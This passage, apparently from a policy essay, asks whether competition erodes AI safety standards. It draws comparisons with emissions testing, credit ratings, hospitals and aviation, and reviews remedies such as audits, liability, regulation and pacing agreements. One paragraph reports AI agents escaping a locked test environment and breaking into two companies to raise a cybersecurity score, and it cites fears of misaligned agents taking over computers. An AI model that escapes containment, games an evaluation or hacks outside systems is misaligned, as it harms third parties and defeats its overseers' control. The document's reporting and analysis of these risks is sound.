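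Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December. Character.AI valued the bid at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which had already hired most of Character.AI's staff, agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of the company's intellectual property.

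The company now said that the buyer would receive no accounts belonging to under-18s and none of their data, an improvement on the November terms. But the attorneys general had also asked the court to protect chats that users wrote as minors. The sale apparently still includes the account of someone who wrote chats at 16 and is now 19, and the account of a child who gave a false age.

Adults' chats move to the buyer with the app. Character.AI denied that this amounted to selling data to a data buyer, because the new owner would keep the service running and users would keep access to their characters and conversations. That distinction is fair, since many users want to keep their characters, but it doesn't prevent the buyer from also using the chats for something else. The company said the buyer was committed to high standards of safety and privacy, but such a general commitment is much weaker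 than a condition in a court order. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

The cash price is little more than a dollar per American account, and it also covers the brand, the app and the AI models. Many users would probably have paid more than that to keep their conversations private, but they had no way to bid together.

Bidders can compete on protections as well as price. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, its co-founder and a non-profit institute won the auction for its customers' DNA data with a $305 million bid. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025) reports that they accepted new limits on how the data could be used and still bid nearly $50 million more than a drug company. A buyer who cares about the customers or its own reputation may therefore win, but customers can't count on such a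 buyer bidding.

### Protections that followed lawsuits

Lawsuits and regulators have a better record than competition at protecting minors. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for teenagers after families sued, and it excluded minors' accounts from the sale after the states objected. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. Timing alone doesn't prove that a lawsuit caused a change, and bad publicity may have mattered as much as the legal risk. But customers had always been free to leave, and the companies made these changes only after families sued.

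The law has done less to protect privacy. King and colleagues cite research finding that companies typically improve the design of their privacy policies only after a regulator orders it or someone sues. When the Stanford study appeared, American regulators had made three companies delete personal data and the algorithms trained on it, but had not acted against any large developer of language models over privacy. One reason may be that a family can point to a child whom a chatbot harmed, whereas people whose conversations helped train a model will probably never know how those conversations were used.

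## What competition has done to standards in other industries

The record of AI companies is short and covers only a handful of firms, so it is hard to separate the effect of competition from other changes. Some other industries offer better comparisons. For example, thousands of garages in New York State do exactly the same job, some with many rivals nearby and some with none.

### Vehicle emissions tests

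New York requires cars to pass regular emissions tests at licensed private garages. A garage's customer wants the car to pass whether or not it pollutes, and the people who breathe the exhaust aren't part of the transaction. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) compared 28 million tests done at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010.

Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised the chance of passing by 0.09 percentage points, after adjustment for the neighbourhood and the car's make, model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first competitor probably had about three times that effect. The researchers estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests if no garage had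 had a competitor that close.

New York State sets the price of a car test, at the time about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete by charging less, but they could compete by being lenient. Most of them also repair cars, which brings in far more money than testing, and owners whose cars had failed were 11% less likely to return the following year. The state audited every garage at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, but competition still made garages more lenient.

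Bennett and colleagues accept that they can't prove competition caused the leniency. Garages may open in places where cars are cleaner for reasons the data don't capture. But their other comparisons make competition the most likely explanation. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Competition also had no clear effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely than others to switch garages when alternatives are nearby.

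Competition also had more effect where cheating was easier. A car's computer stores a fault code when it detects a problem that could raise emissions. A mechanic can clear the codes just before the test, but this also resets several self-checks, which take a good deal of driving to complete. The rules let cars from 2000 or earlier take the test with two self-checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points but hardly changed that of the newer ones. Part of the difference may be because newer cars have fewer faults to hide. Even so, the result suggests that a test can stay strict under the same competitive pressure if it is harder to cheat on.

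Bennett and colleagues conclude that new garages led the race to the bottom, because their pass rates rose faster with the number of competitors. But the estimates also imply that a new garage was stricter than an established one in the same position, passing fewer cars, unless it had at least five competitors nearby. The average garage had fewer than two.

Carmakers have also cheated on emissions. Volkswagen installed devices that detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and changed how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating of this kind.

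### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating and wants a high one, because it makes borrowing cheaper. Investors use the rating for free and lose money if it is too generous.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the American credit rating market until a third agency, Fitch, grew. In a typical industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Its average share grew much faster in some industries than in others, rising from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in most of transport. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to find out how the two older agencies responded.

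Companies' credit ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share increased by 14 percentage points, about one company in five moved up a step on the rating scale. If each company is compared only with itself over time, the figure falls to one in nine and is less certain.

The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch had a small market share, companies S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. The ratio was only 2.2 where Fitch had a large share. Sophisticated investors may learn to discount generous ratings, but many pension funds and insurers must follow rules based on them.

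Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that a new competitor gives agencies less reason to be accurate, because it reduces the future profits that a reputation for accuracy would bring. Inaccurate ratings are also slow to detect, since a bond may not mature for 10 or 20 years. The pattern doesn't seem to come from companies shopping around for the most lenient agency, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all corporate bonds even if the borrower doesn't pay for the rating. The effect was strongest for companies with heavy debts, which have the most to gain from a high rating.

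Other researchers dispute the result. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) did not find that competition inflated ratings after adjusting for unobserved differences between industries, which could have both attracted Fitch and raised ratings. Evidence on government ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that from 2000 to 2016, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Stronger regulatory pressure made agencies less likely to inflate ratings to win business.

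Competition can also make such judgements better. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found benefits from competition among stock market analysts. Investors indirectly pay these analysts and soon learn whether a short-term forecast was right. Becker and Milbourn also cite work that found that ratings of insurance companies improved when a second agency entered a market that had only one.

Garages and rating agencies are inspectors, so these studies may apply more directly to outside testers of AI than to the developers. If developers choose and pay their own testers, the testers will have the same reason to be lenient.

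### Hospitals

A patient who chooses a hospital suffers if the care is bad. In 2006, England's National Health Service (NHS) began requiring family doctors to offer patients a choice of several hospitals for planned treatment. Hospitals could not compete on price, because treatment was free to patients and the government paid a fixed amount for each case. Economic theory predicts that quality will rise under these conditions, provided the fixed payment exceeds the cost of treating one more patient.

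*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared hospitals before and after the reform, which gave patients in cities many more options but changed much less for those with only one hospital nearby. Before the reform, heart attack patients were more likely to die in hospitals with many rivals than in hospitals with few, but afterwards they were less likely to. For a hospital whose local market was 10% less concentrated, the reform lowered the heart attack death rate by about a third of a percentage point, from an average of 13%. The paper also found a smaller fall in the death rate from all causes, and no increase in spending.

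According to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), the final article, published in 2013, estimated a 2.3 percentage point difference in heart attack survival between hospitals with the most and the least competition. It valued the lives saved at almost $500 million in 2007 alone.

Patients did respond to quality, since hospitals with low heart attack death rates before the reform gained more patients for planned treatment than hospitals with high ones. But people having a heart attack seldom choose where the ambulance takes them, so hospitals were not competing directly for the patients whose survival improved. Competition for planned treatment may have improved their survival by leading to better management of the whole hospital. The American Economic Association mentions a later study that found better management in English hospitals with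 more competitors.

Competition had the opposite effect in the same health service in the 1990s. Hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities, which could bargain over price but had little information about quality. In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) found that heart attack death rates were higher where hospitals had more competitors, and that the gap was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. In the published version, Propper and colleagues (2008) report that competition also shortened waiting times. Hospitals seem to have improved measures that buyers could see, such as waiting times, by letting less visible aspects of care get worse.

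Even the later reform did not improve everything. In *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020) studied planned operations, for which patients could choose their hospital, and measured the share of patients readmitted as emergencies within 28 days. Relative to a hospital with no rivals, the reform raised that share at a hospital with an average number of rivals by 0.57 percentage points after hip replacements (from 5.72%) and by 0.30 points after knee replacements (from 1.9%). It had no effect on the quality of heart bypass operations.

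The likely reason is that the fixed payment for a hip or knee replacement was well below its cost. A hospital that improved these operations would attract more patients and lose money on each. Hospitals with more rivals also made hip and knee patients wait longer for surgery and sent them home sooner. Moscelli and colleagues did find that the reform reduced deaths among heart attack patients, in line with Gaynor and colleagues' result.

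### Aviation

Aircraft makers and airlines compete fiercely, and being first with a new kind of automation could be very profitable. In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a 2020 report for the University of California, Berkeley, Will Hunt examined whether competition was driving the industry to adopt AI carelessly, and did not find a race to the bottom. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, describes a measured approach that begins with uses not critical to safety.

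Several features of aircraft manufacturing discourage haste. A regulator has to certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, so a manufacturer that cuts its tests short may gain no time. When an airliner crashes, the public hears about it within hours, and investigators usually find and publish the cause, so customers know whom to blame. The companies responsible then face lawsuits, lost orders and perhaps a grounded fleet, and can expect to pay for much of the harm.

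The airline industry also learns from mistakes that don't cause crashes. Anyone who works in aviation can report a safety problem anonymously and without fear of punishment, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). Analysts combine these reports with other data to look for warning signs. The risk of dying as a passenger on an American airline is now less than 1 in 98 million.

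Hunt's report is a case study with no comparison group, unlike the studies of garages and hospitals, so it can't show which of these features matters most or whether any of them would be enough alone. The features also failed in the case of the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed under pressure from a more efficient Airbus model, and the American regulator left much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, whereas a lenient garage would probably take much longer to catch.

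Hunt also notes that developers update AI much faster than manufacturers update aircraft, and that AI's inner workings are harder to inspect than ordinary software's. If certification took years, developers would often have replaced a model before it was certified.

### Environmental rules

Governments can also race to the bottom, by relaxing pollution rules to attract factories. Studies have found that American states respond to one another, but whether they race downwards has depended on the period and the rules examined.

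The expected race to weaken pollution rules often doesn't happen because complying with them is a small part of most manufacturers' costs. Wages, transport and access to customers usually matter more, so a state that relaxes its rules may attract few factories. Its residents also breathe much of the resulting pollution and can vote against the officials who allowed it. Federal law has set minimum standards since the 1970s, which limits how far a state can lower its own.

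Strict rules can even spread. Carmakers don't want to lose California's customers, so they build cars that meet its emissions standards, and other states can then adopt the same standards at little extra cost. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect. The effect depends on a large market, since a manufacturer might stop selling in a small state with unusual rules.

These restraints are weaker when pollution crosses a border, because the people it harms can't vote in the state that allowed it. They are also weaker in industries where the rules are expensive to follow. This may partly explain why a race appeared in surface mining, where companies have to restore the land afterwards.

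### Where general-purpose AI fits

The table compares the markets with ordinary AI failures, such as an assistant deleting a customer's files, and with catastrophic ones, which would include a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

| Market | What the customer wants | Who is harmed by low standards | Can people see and trace a failure? | Can the price fall? | Effect of competition on standards |
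|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | A pass | The public | Rarely | No | Lower |
| Corporate credit ratings | A high rating | Investors | Often only after years | Yes | Lower, but disputed |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Low prices, short waits | Patients | Rarely | Yes | Lower for heart attacks |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Good care | Patients | Partly | No | Higher for heart attacks, lower for hips and knees |
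| Airliners | Safe, cheap travel | Mostly passengers | Yes | Yes | No race found in the use of AI |
| AI, ordinary failures | Useful, reliable help | Mostly customers | Often | Yes | Probably higher |
| AI, catastrophic failures | Useful help with few refusals | Mostly the public | Rarely before a disaster | Yes | Probably lower |

The last column for AI is an inference from the other industries. Each differs from AI in many ways, and five markets are too few to show which feature matters most.

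What customers want seems to matter more than whether firms can lower their prices. Garages that test emissions and English hospitals after 2006 both had fixed prices, which pushed them to compete on quality as their customers saw it. That meant survival for patients and a passed test for owners of polluting cars. A fixed price also doesn't protect standards if it is below cost, as the hip and knee operations show.

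For ordinary failures, a company that uses an AI model resembles the patient. It pays for the model, suffers when the model fails, and usually knows which developer to blame. Competition should therefore make models more reliable at everyday tasks. But AI developers can also undercut each other on price, as hospitals could in the 1990s, and they may then neglect whatever customers are slowest to notice.

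Some customers want lenient AI products, just as some car owners want lenient emissions tests. A student may prefer an assistant that writes the whole essay, and a lonely teenager may prefer a companion app that never ends a conversation. Competition can then make a product worse for its users, even though they chose it freely and can see exactly what it does.

For catastrophic failures, AI looks more like emissions testing. Almost no customers want a disaster, but many dislike models that refuse harmless requests, and a developer can please them by loosening its safeguards. The people at risk are mostly not customers. If a developer skips a test, nothing may go wrong for years. If someone then uses a model in an attack, investigators may struggle to establish which model it was or how much it helped.

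A disaster that investigators could trace to one developer would be as public as a plane crash, and might ruin the company. This gives developers a reason to be careful that garages don't have. But airliners became safe partly because investigators could study many crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people, and manufacturers could correct the faults they found. The worst AI failures may be too rare for developers to learn much from them in advance, and may cause more damage than any company could pay for. American regulators also have to certify a new airliner before it enters service, but a developer can release a new AI model without certification.

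## What can stop the slide

Developers may cut protections because buyers can't see them, because a good reputation no longer increases profits, because early release wins customers, or because the harm falls on people other than their customers. Few remedies deal with more than one of these causes.

### Showing buyers what they can't see

In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Inspectors had scored kitchens before, but few diners knew the results. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C.

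Later research did not support the most important of these results, the fall in illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the largest salmonella outbreak in Southern California's history had occurred shortly before grading began. Illness was therefore likely to fall anyway, and it fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Grades also lose their value if inspectors are generous. Ho had earlier found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A.

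Crash tests have a clearer record, partly because they directly measure how well a car protects a dummy. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier. Eight of the first 11 luxury cars did badly, and manufacturers strengthened their designs. In 2016, the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one did well again. Some manufacturers had improved mainly the side that the institute tested. AI developers could likewise improve mainly what a fixed set of safety tests measures, so testers would have to keep changing the tests.

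An imperfect audit can still help. In the earlier AI assistant example, careful developers cover their costs only if buyers think an assistant has at least a 0.7 chance of being careful. Suppose careful developers always pass an audit and careless ones pass with probability f. If buyers believe a share b of all developers is careful, the careful share among those with a certificate is b/(b + (1 − b)f). The table gives the highest f at which that share still reaches 0.7.

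| Market trust before the audit (b) | Highest pass rate for careless developers (f) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 5% |

A lenient audit is enough to stop the slide soon after a scandal, but once trust has collapsed, the audit has to be almost infallible. Its effect also depends on what buyers believe the pass rate is. If they think an auditor passes everyone, its certificate is worthless to them, even if the auditor is actually strict.

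Auditors who depend on the companies they audit are hard to trust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

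*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that an evaluator paid much less than the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and one paid about the same will depend on people who have invested in the company. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its misleading accounts.

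An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are paid can make their reports more accurate. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned auditors to about half of the factories in the study, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. A public agency could pay AI evaluators in the same way, although it would have far fewer qualified people to choose from.

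Even a perfect certificate would do little for tests that mainly protect people other than the buyer.

### Making neglect expensive

Liability can make a developer count the harm to those other people. As Choi and colleagues found, though, a monopolist should pay for only part of the harm, because it receives only part of the benefit. Their condition for the right amount can be written as a balance of two ratios:

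unpaid harm / liability = customers' benefit / profit

Suppose a disaster would do 300 of harm, and customers gain 2 from a safe product for every 1 of profit the firm makes. The firm receives a third of the benefit, so it should be liable for a third of the harm, or 100. It then makes the same choice as someone who counted all the benefit and all the harm. If it had to pay the full 300, it would hold back products worth releasing. Courts would struggle to apply this rule because they would have to estimate what customers gain. The rule also doesn't correct competing firms' incentive to take each other's customers.

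Liability also can't exceed what a firm can pay. Imagine a company with assets of 100 that can save 3 by skipping a test. Skipping it adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 of harm. If customers gain as much as the company earns, the right liability is 500. Skipping the test would then add 5 to expected damages, so the test is worth running. But the company can lose only its 100, so skipping adds just 1 to its expected loss, and it skips the test. This limit matters most for small developers and companies close to failure. The largest developers could pay for all but the worst accidents, if their value didn't collapse when the news came out.

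Compulsory insurance can remove the limit if the insurer can tell which companies have run the test. An insurer covering the 500 would charge 5 more for skipping it, so the company would test. If the insurer can't tell, it charges the same premium either way, and the company no longer risks even its own 100. Insurers therefore need the same inspections as buyers, but they have more reason to demand them because they pay for the accidents.

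Each American nuclear reactor operator must buy about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Sharing liability in this way would give AI developers a reason to report a careless rival instead of copying it. But US law also caps what the nuclear industry pays, so the public would bear much of the cost of a very large accident. Insurers also know far less about AI than about nuclear power. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude harm from generative AI.

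Regulators can also punish false assurances before anyone proves an injury. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. An investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing, but if this one leads to penalties for broken promises, developers' assurances will become more believable. Developers may also make fewer and vaguer assurances to avoid penalties.

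### A common floor

A legal minimum keeps careless companies from undercutting careful ones. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules for the most capable models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of very large models, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same companies | Developers of the most capable models that choose to sign |
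| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, answer to a new state office | Assess and reduce severe risks, usually with outside evaluators, and report to the EU's AI Office by the time of release |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
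| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None under the code, but up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Published in July 2025, with the Commission able to impose fines since August 2026 |

The two American laws mainly make companies keep their own promises. SB 53 forbids large developers from making false statements about how they follow their frameworks, which discourages them from secretly cutting protections. But a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could have dropped its pause commitment without breaking this law. The penalties are also tiny for companies that spend billions on computing.

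The EU code goes further, because it describes what an adequate risk assessment contains and calls for outsiders to check the assessment. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

None of these rules removes the advantage of releasing first, but a waiting period that applied to everyone would come closer. In the earlier game with two firms, a rule requiring both to test would prevent the outcome in which neither does. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order with a 30-day period for reviewing powerful models before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but he delayed signing it after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

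Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei responded that the order should go further and require tests for risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that made this case, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree so slow that it takes a day to greet another tree. When institutions move this slowly, a rule can fall behind the technology even if every company obeys it.

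### When rivals slow down without a government

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit will hold back voluntarily. Each firm can change its speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than AI can. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research.

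Suppose that a year at full speed adds 50 percentage points to a firm's profit growth, and that a rival's year at full speed subtracts 30. Safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both keep to the speed of safety research, their profits grow by 10%. Racing therefore adds 10 points of growth, so if the yearly risk of disaster from outpacing safety research is below 10%, both firms race, because they would not gain from slowing down even if they did it together.

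If its rival races whatever happens, a firm that drops to half speed gives up 25 points of growth, so it keeps racing unless the risk is above 25%. Between 10% and 25%, the firms may both pace or both race, depending on what they expect of each other. Both would prefer that they both pace. They can sustain this if each paces for as long as the other does and races forever if the other speeds up.

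Faster safety research helps, mainly because firms then lose less growth by pacing themselves. At four-fifths of full speed, one threshold falls from 10% to 4% and the other from 25% to 10%. But a firm that is far ahead of safety research may not stop even when the risk is high, because it would have to wait too long for the research to catch up.

A firm can punish a rival for racing only if it can see the rival's progress. Companies often have stronger models internally than they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before each firm's progress becomes public. The delay lets a firm race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above and future profits discounted at 30% a year, pacing lasts only if the delay is shorter than the limit in the table.

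| Yearly risk while AI is ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which both firms still pace |
|---|---|
| 11% | 4 months |
| 12% | 8 months |
| 15% | 22 months |
| 20% | 4.6 years |

A delay of a few months is harmless when the danger is great, but it ruins cooperation when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Embedded evaluators could help by reporting on models before release. Their reports would be useful to competitors as well as customers, and a company might invite evaluators in to convince its rivals that it was holding back.

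The model has only two firms, and they worry about disaster solely because it would end their profits. They would ignore an accident that killed strangers but left both firms in business. Unlike real companies, they also agree on how dangerous AI is and how far safety research has come.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives less reason for hope about restraint by one company. In its model, each laboratory chooses a fixed pace, so the laboratories can't reward or punish one another over time. If one of three racing laboratories slowed to the pace best for all of them jointly, the other two would cut the share of computing power they spend on making AI more capable only from 50% to 35%. The chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three slowed down.

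The same paper finds that sharing discoveries could also end the race. If every laboratory immediately published what it learned about AI's capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### Warnings that reach competitors

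A developer that warns people to defend against a dangerous ability in its model also reveals that it may have made progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) begins with Anthropic's announcement on April 7, 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and helped defenders fix the flaws. Sam Altman later called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI expanded its own programme of restricted access for cybersecurity work soon after the announcement. Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans.

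In Ding's model, a laboratory with proof of a danger decides whether to publish it. Defenders respond by reducing the danger. A rival then decides whether to speed up its research, which benefits the rival only if the laboratory is likely enough to be advanced. Advanced laboratories are harmed more when a rival speeds up, because they have a lead to lose, so they withhold their proof more often.

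Rewards for warnings can therefore backfire. Suppose that 60% of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and that a rival gains by speeding up only if there is at least a 50% chance that the laboratory giving the warning is advanced. Being pursued lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 4 and a less advanced one's by 2, while preparing a warning lowers a laboratory's payoff by anything from 0 to 20. The table shows the effect of raising the benefit of giving a warning from 2 to 4.

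| | Benefit of 2 | Benefit of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous findings that laboratories disclose | 6% | 12% |
| Chance that a warning makes the rival speed up | 25% | 50% |
| Dangerous findings that lead the rival to speed up | 1.5% | 6% |
| Warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 50% | 50% |

Doubling the benefit doubles the number of warnings but quadruples how often the rival speeds up. An official who looked only at the published warnings would see more of them, all accurate and from the same mix of laboratories, and might not notice that the rival was speeding up more often.

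Warnings still make everyone safer on balance if the laboratory gives them only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, because it would stay silent if it expected the rival's response to add more danger than the defenders removed. A subsidy can remove this safeguard by paying laboratories for warnings that do more harm than good. Ding also finds that a confidential channel, which reaches fewer people, can make rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning.

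Everyone in this model believes the warning, because the laboratory can prove the danger. If defenders distrusted the laboratory and dismissed a real warning as marketing, they would fix nothing, but a rival might still take it as a sign of progress and speed up. Independent confirmation would help the defenders, but it would also make the rival more confident that the laboratory had found something.

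### The call to pace the frontier

Pressure for a joint slowdown grew in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman paused training at OpenAI and later said developers might have to pace their work so society could prepare. That month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible.

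In a September essay, Amodei called for the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei thought an extra year or two would be valuable now because current models show many of the relevant faults, whereas a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

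The plan has three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals do. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Under Amodei's "pacing", training and technical progress can continue, but developers and evaluators have time to make each model safe.

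Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expressed support. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

An agreement between competitors to delay their products may be illegal. American courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, and judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. A good motive may not make an agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because low bids might lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this race-to-the-bottom argument, holding that antitrust law does not allow a defense that competition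 itself is unreasonable.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust cases may deter even useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests and sharing information about dangers. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026) that the law might prevent one. Congress could protect safety work with an exemption like the one for companies that share information about cyberattacks. An analysis in Lawfare suggests that regulators could instead promise to judge honest safety research under the rule of reason.

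AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By September 21, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of already agreeing to slow down at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

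*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes ways to organise safety talks without one. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors were still debating in November whether existing law already separates genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. Much of the cooperation companies need is easier to defend than a joint delay. They can share news of a dangerous flaw or a better test without agreeing on release dates, and a company that invites evaluators in on its own has made no agreement with a competitor.

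### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that its controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

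President Trump called the one-page text "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to the president, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text leaves open whether its terms will later become law.

The accord sets no penalties or speed limits, and companies don't have to publish the audits. A good result may therefore reassure a company's board without helping customers compare developers. The audits could improve safety work, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests that racing would offset part of the gain. In its scenario, if every laboratory raised the share of computing power it devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, they would also race faster, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common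 speed limit would reduce it to 4%.

### Protection for incumbents

Safety rules can keep new competitors out. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, Karpf compares the proposals of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei to a case in which brand-name drug makers designed the approval process for generics and made it so expensive that none reached the market. Amodei wants the government to be able to block leading models that fail independent safety tests. Such a rule could be hardest on developers who let anyone download their models, because they can't add safeguards to every copy later. Karpf adds that Anthropic already does the kind of testing it wants the law to require, so its rivals would bear more of the new costs.

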